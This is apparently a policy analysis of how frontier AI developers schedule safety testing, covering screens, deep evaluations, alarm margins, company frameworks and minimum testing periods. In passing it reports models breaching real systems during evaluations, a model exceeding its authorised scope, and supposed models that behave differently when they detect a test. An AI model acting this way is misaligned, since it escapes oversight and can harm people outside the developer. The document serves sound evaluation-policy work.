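Deep-testing every release is a good use of money, even when the screen finds no failures. Suppose the developer releases four of the 50 checkpoints. Deep-testing all four adds $700,000, for a total of $2.1 million, and gives the developer the same 95% chance of catching a failure in a released version as the $10 million schedule. Spending the same amount on four checkpoints chosen at random would raise the share of all failures caught only from 76% to 77.5%.

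Testing schedules should treat wide use inside the company as a release. The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic later found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Deep evaluations can be dangerous, so the developer has to secure the test environment before starting one.

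The developer also has to find out whether the screen really catches 80% of failures, and learning this from routine results is slow when there are only two failures a year. If the developer deep-tested four checkpoints a year that had passed the screen, the chance of finding even one missed failure in a given year would be about 3%.

A faster way to estimate the screen's detection rate is to train some checkpoints with deliberate flaws and screen them. If the screen caught 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 67% to 89%. Screening all 50 would cost $100,000, not counting the training. Deliberate flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the detection rate for natural flaws could be lower.

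A developer can also introduce the schedule gradually. AISI recommends trying its early-stopping software in "shadow mode", where the full test still runs and the software records what it would have skipped. A developer could do the same with a screen by running every deep evaluation for a few months and noting which ones the screen would have ruled out.

### When both tests miss the same failures

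The 76% figure assumes that the deep evaluation is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not the screen caught it. If the screen also misses every failure that the deep evaluation misses, the tiered schedule does slightly better, catching 80%, because the deep evaluation confirms every failure the screen flags.

The deep evaluation is a worse backup when it misses the same failures as the screen. If the two tests' misses were independent, deep-testing a release would catch 95% of the failures that got past the screen. That would fall to 75% if the screen also missed every failure the deep evaluation missed, because the deep evaluation would then miss five of every 20 failures that got past the screen.

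Overlap also matters when a failure persists from one checkpoint to the next. If each round of testing had an independent 76% chance of catching it, three rounds would catch it 99% of the time. But if the screen misses the failure because no item covers the topic, later rounds will miss it for the same reason.

The more serious problem is failures that neither test can detect. Detection rates leave these out because they are measured on known or planted failures. Suppose a quarter of real failures appear only when the model does not detect that it is being tested, and it can easily detect both tests. The tiered schedule then catches 57% of all failures, and deep-testing everything catches 71%. Lowering the alarm level would not help with the hidden quarter. A deep evaluation should therefore be more than a larger version of the screen. It should use different items, a different grader and,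 if possible, different people. Replayed conversations and sampling after release can catch some of the failures that both tests miss.

### Safety margins

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. The alarm level has to be below the dangerous level by enough to cover two things: the progress that models will make before the developer can test again and respond, and any ability that the screen fails to reveal. If ability doubles every d months, t is the time in months until the next test has taken effect, and the true ability is u times what the screen measures, then

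**alarm level = dangerous level / (2^(t/d) × u)**

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Ability doubles every four months, the developer screens every six months, and a deep evaluation and new safeguards take another two months. Over those eight months, ability grows fourfold. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the measured time horizon about sevenfold, so u could be 7 for a cheap screen. The alarm level should then be 40/(4 × 7), or about 1.4 hours.

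Screening every month would allow an alarm level of 3.4 hours. If screening stayed at every six months but the screen underestimated ability by only a factor of two, the alarm level could be 5 hours. In this example, improving the screen helps more than running it more often. If ability started to double every two months, the original schedule would need an alarm level of only 21 minutes.

Developers rarely know these quantities well. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that existing techniques did not allow confident predictions of it. Anthropic had instead relied on rough predictions and observed trends.

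A large margin can also make the alarm useless. At an alarm level of 1.4 hours, every recent frontier model would set it off, so screening would not reduce testing. The developer can then apply safeguards as if a model were dangerous, without settling whether it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach requires extra safeguards rather than extra tests, and probably means refusing some requests from legitimate users.

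### What the current frameworks require

The three companies' main rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code.

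| Rules | What prompts an assessment | Depth | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The calendar, or a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | A report on the risks of all public models and the riskiest internal ones | A report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold | Automated tests, then "deep dives" if an internal safety group asks for them | None |
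| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version with important new abilities | A full assessment, with lighter checks on later versions | None |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | A material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident | A full risk assessment, with lighter tests at trigger points | A decision every six months on whether to update the model's report |

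OpenAI's framework is closest to the tiered schedule above. Every covered model goes through automated tests with alarm levels set in advance. Deep dives can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. If a model reaches no alarm level, the safety group may decide that no further action is needed. The framework's introduction mentions periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but the testing rules set no interval for them. In the hypothetical year, catching the 20% of failures that the screen misses would therefore depend on the group's judgement.

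OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move an important check from the weeks before release to a much earlier stage.

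Anthropic has moved towards assessing risk at regular intervals. In 2024, it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite from February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports, which do not have to coincide with releases. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports go further than those published with each model because they assess the overall level of risk.

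To cover the gaps between reports, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. These rules set how often Anthropic must explain its reasoning, but not how many tests it must run. Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

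Google's update added "Tracked Capability Levels", which call for a proportionate response to significant risks before they become severe. It also explained how the company decides whether a new version needs a full assessment. After a round of post-training, staff look at the model's size, origin and benchmark results, and may run short versions of the risk tests.

Google's alert thresholds are meant to trigger early enough to cover the time until the next full assessment. If progress outpaces this buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also change a threshold after an alert if the model still seems far from the critical level. This is sensible when a deep evaluation has measured how far away the model is, but raising the threshold repeatedly could use up the buffer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI team member, supports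 the earlier thresholds but criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgement and giving little detail about when outsiders get involved.

Under the EU Code, OpenAI does not have to make a six-month update to a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exemption depends on the developer noticing a change, so the problem of choosing a trigger remains.

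The companies' rules on test depth are mostly qualitative. OpenAI's tests are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, using its highest settings, the best available agent software and a version that hardly ever refuses. Google aims for "appropriate" computing and software. These are reasonable standards, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether a test cost $100 or $10,000 per task.

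### Time pressure before release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to people familiar with the work, some testers had less than a week to check the upcoming o3 model. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final version.

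OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster, that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. The new *Preparedness Framework*, published a few days later, also presents automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent releases. Another part of the framework allows weaker safeguards under some conditions if a competitor goes without them. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) interprets this as a sign of growing commercial pressure.

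OpenAI's answer is convincing for the cheap tests, because running a fixed suite in parallel can cut weeks to hours with no loss of quality. The answer is less convincing for expert red-teaming, where people need time to think of attacks that no existing test contains. The newspaper's best evidence for this is its account of GPT-4, although that comes from one anonymous tester and concerns a much older model.

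According to Anthropic's 2024 review, the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were still improving their methods. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the resulting risk low. A deadline can evidently reduce the quality of a test, so testing more often is not always safer.

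Outside testers report access times that vary widely. METR described its 2025 evaluation of o3 as relatively short and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The complaints to Axios in July 2026 suggest that access is shrinking, but GPT-5.6's private red-teamers had more than a month. A general decline is plausible but hard to measure because there is no complete public record of access times.

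*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could comply by granting a week. The full 30 days would allow a two-week round of tests and about two weeks of repairs, but no time to test the repaired model.

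### Minimum testing periods

A legal minimum would protect testing time from cuts as a launch date approaches. Its value depends on how quickly testers find failures. Suppose a red team takes 30 days on average to find a serious failure, with the same chance of success each day. The team would find it within one week 21% of the time, within 30 days 63%, within 60 days 86% and within 90 days 95%. On these numbers, extending a one-week test to a month is clearly worthwhile, while a third month adds only about nine percentage points.

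The direct cost is moderate. At the hourly rate used earlier, ten experts cost about $250,000 for a month. The delay may cost a developer much more. If a developer releases four models a year and the waits don't overlap with other work, a 30-day minimum adds 120 days of waiting a year.

Delaying a release can also reduce safety when the new model is better behaved than the one it replaces. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stayed within its authorised scope in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. Each extra month before Astra's release left users with only the older model. But Astra was also much better at hacking, which is a good reason to test it for longer.

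A law could exempt small updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are small, and a short round of extra training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Developers could also begin the testing period with an early checkpoint and keep training while outsiders test it. That saves time, but the law would need to specify which changes require a new test.

Basing the length of testing on the screen's result would use the time better. Suppose a release that sets off the alarm gets 60 days of testing and any other gets 14. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the hypothetical year, the average is about 20 days per release. If the red team again needs an average of 30 days to find a serious failure, this rule finds 77% of them, compared with 63% for a flat 30 days of testing. The advantage disappears if the screen is poor. Developers would also have a reason to keep the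 alarm from going off, so an outside body would have to set the alarm level or run the screen.

A minimum testing period should also specify the kind of access and a token budget. Testers who have a month but share one access point, or who can only use a version that refuses most requests, may learn less than a well-equipped team does in a week.

Companies are unlikely to keep to a long minimum on their own. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic gave a similar reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A law would remove this pressure among the companies it covers, but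 they would still face it from competitors abroad.

The Hugging Face breach happened while the model was still in testing, so no waiting period before release would have prevented it. Preventing such cases requires checks before a model gets tools or before a large training run begins. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.
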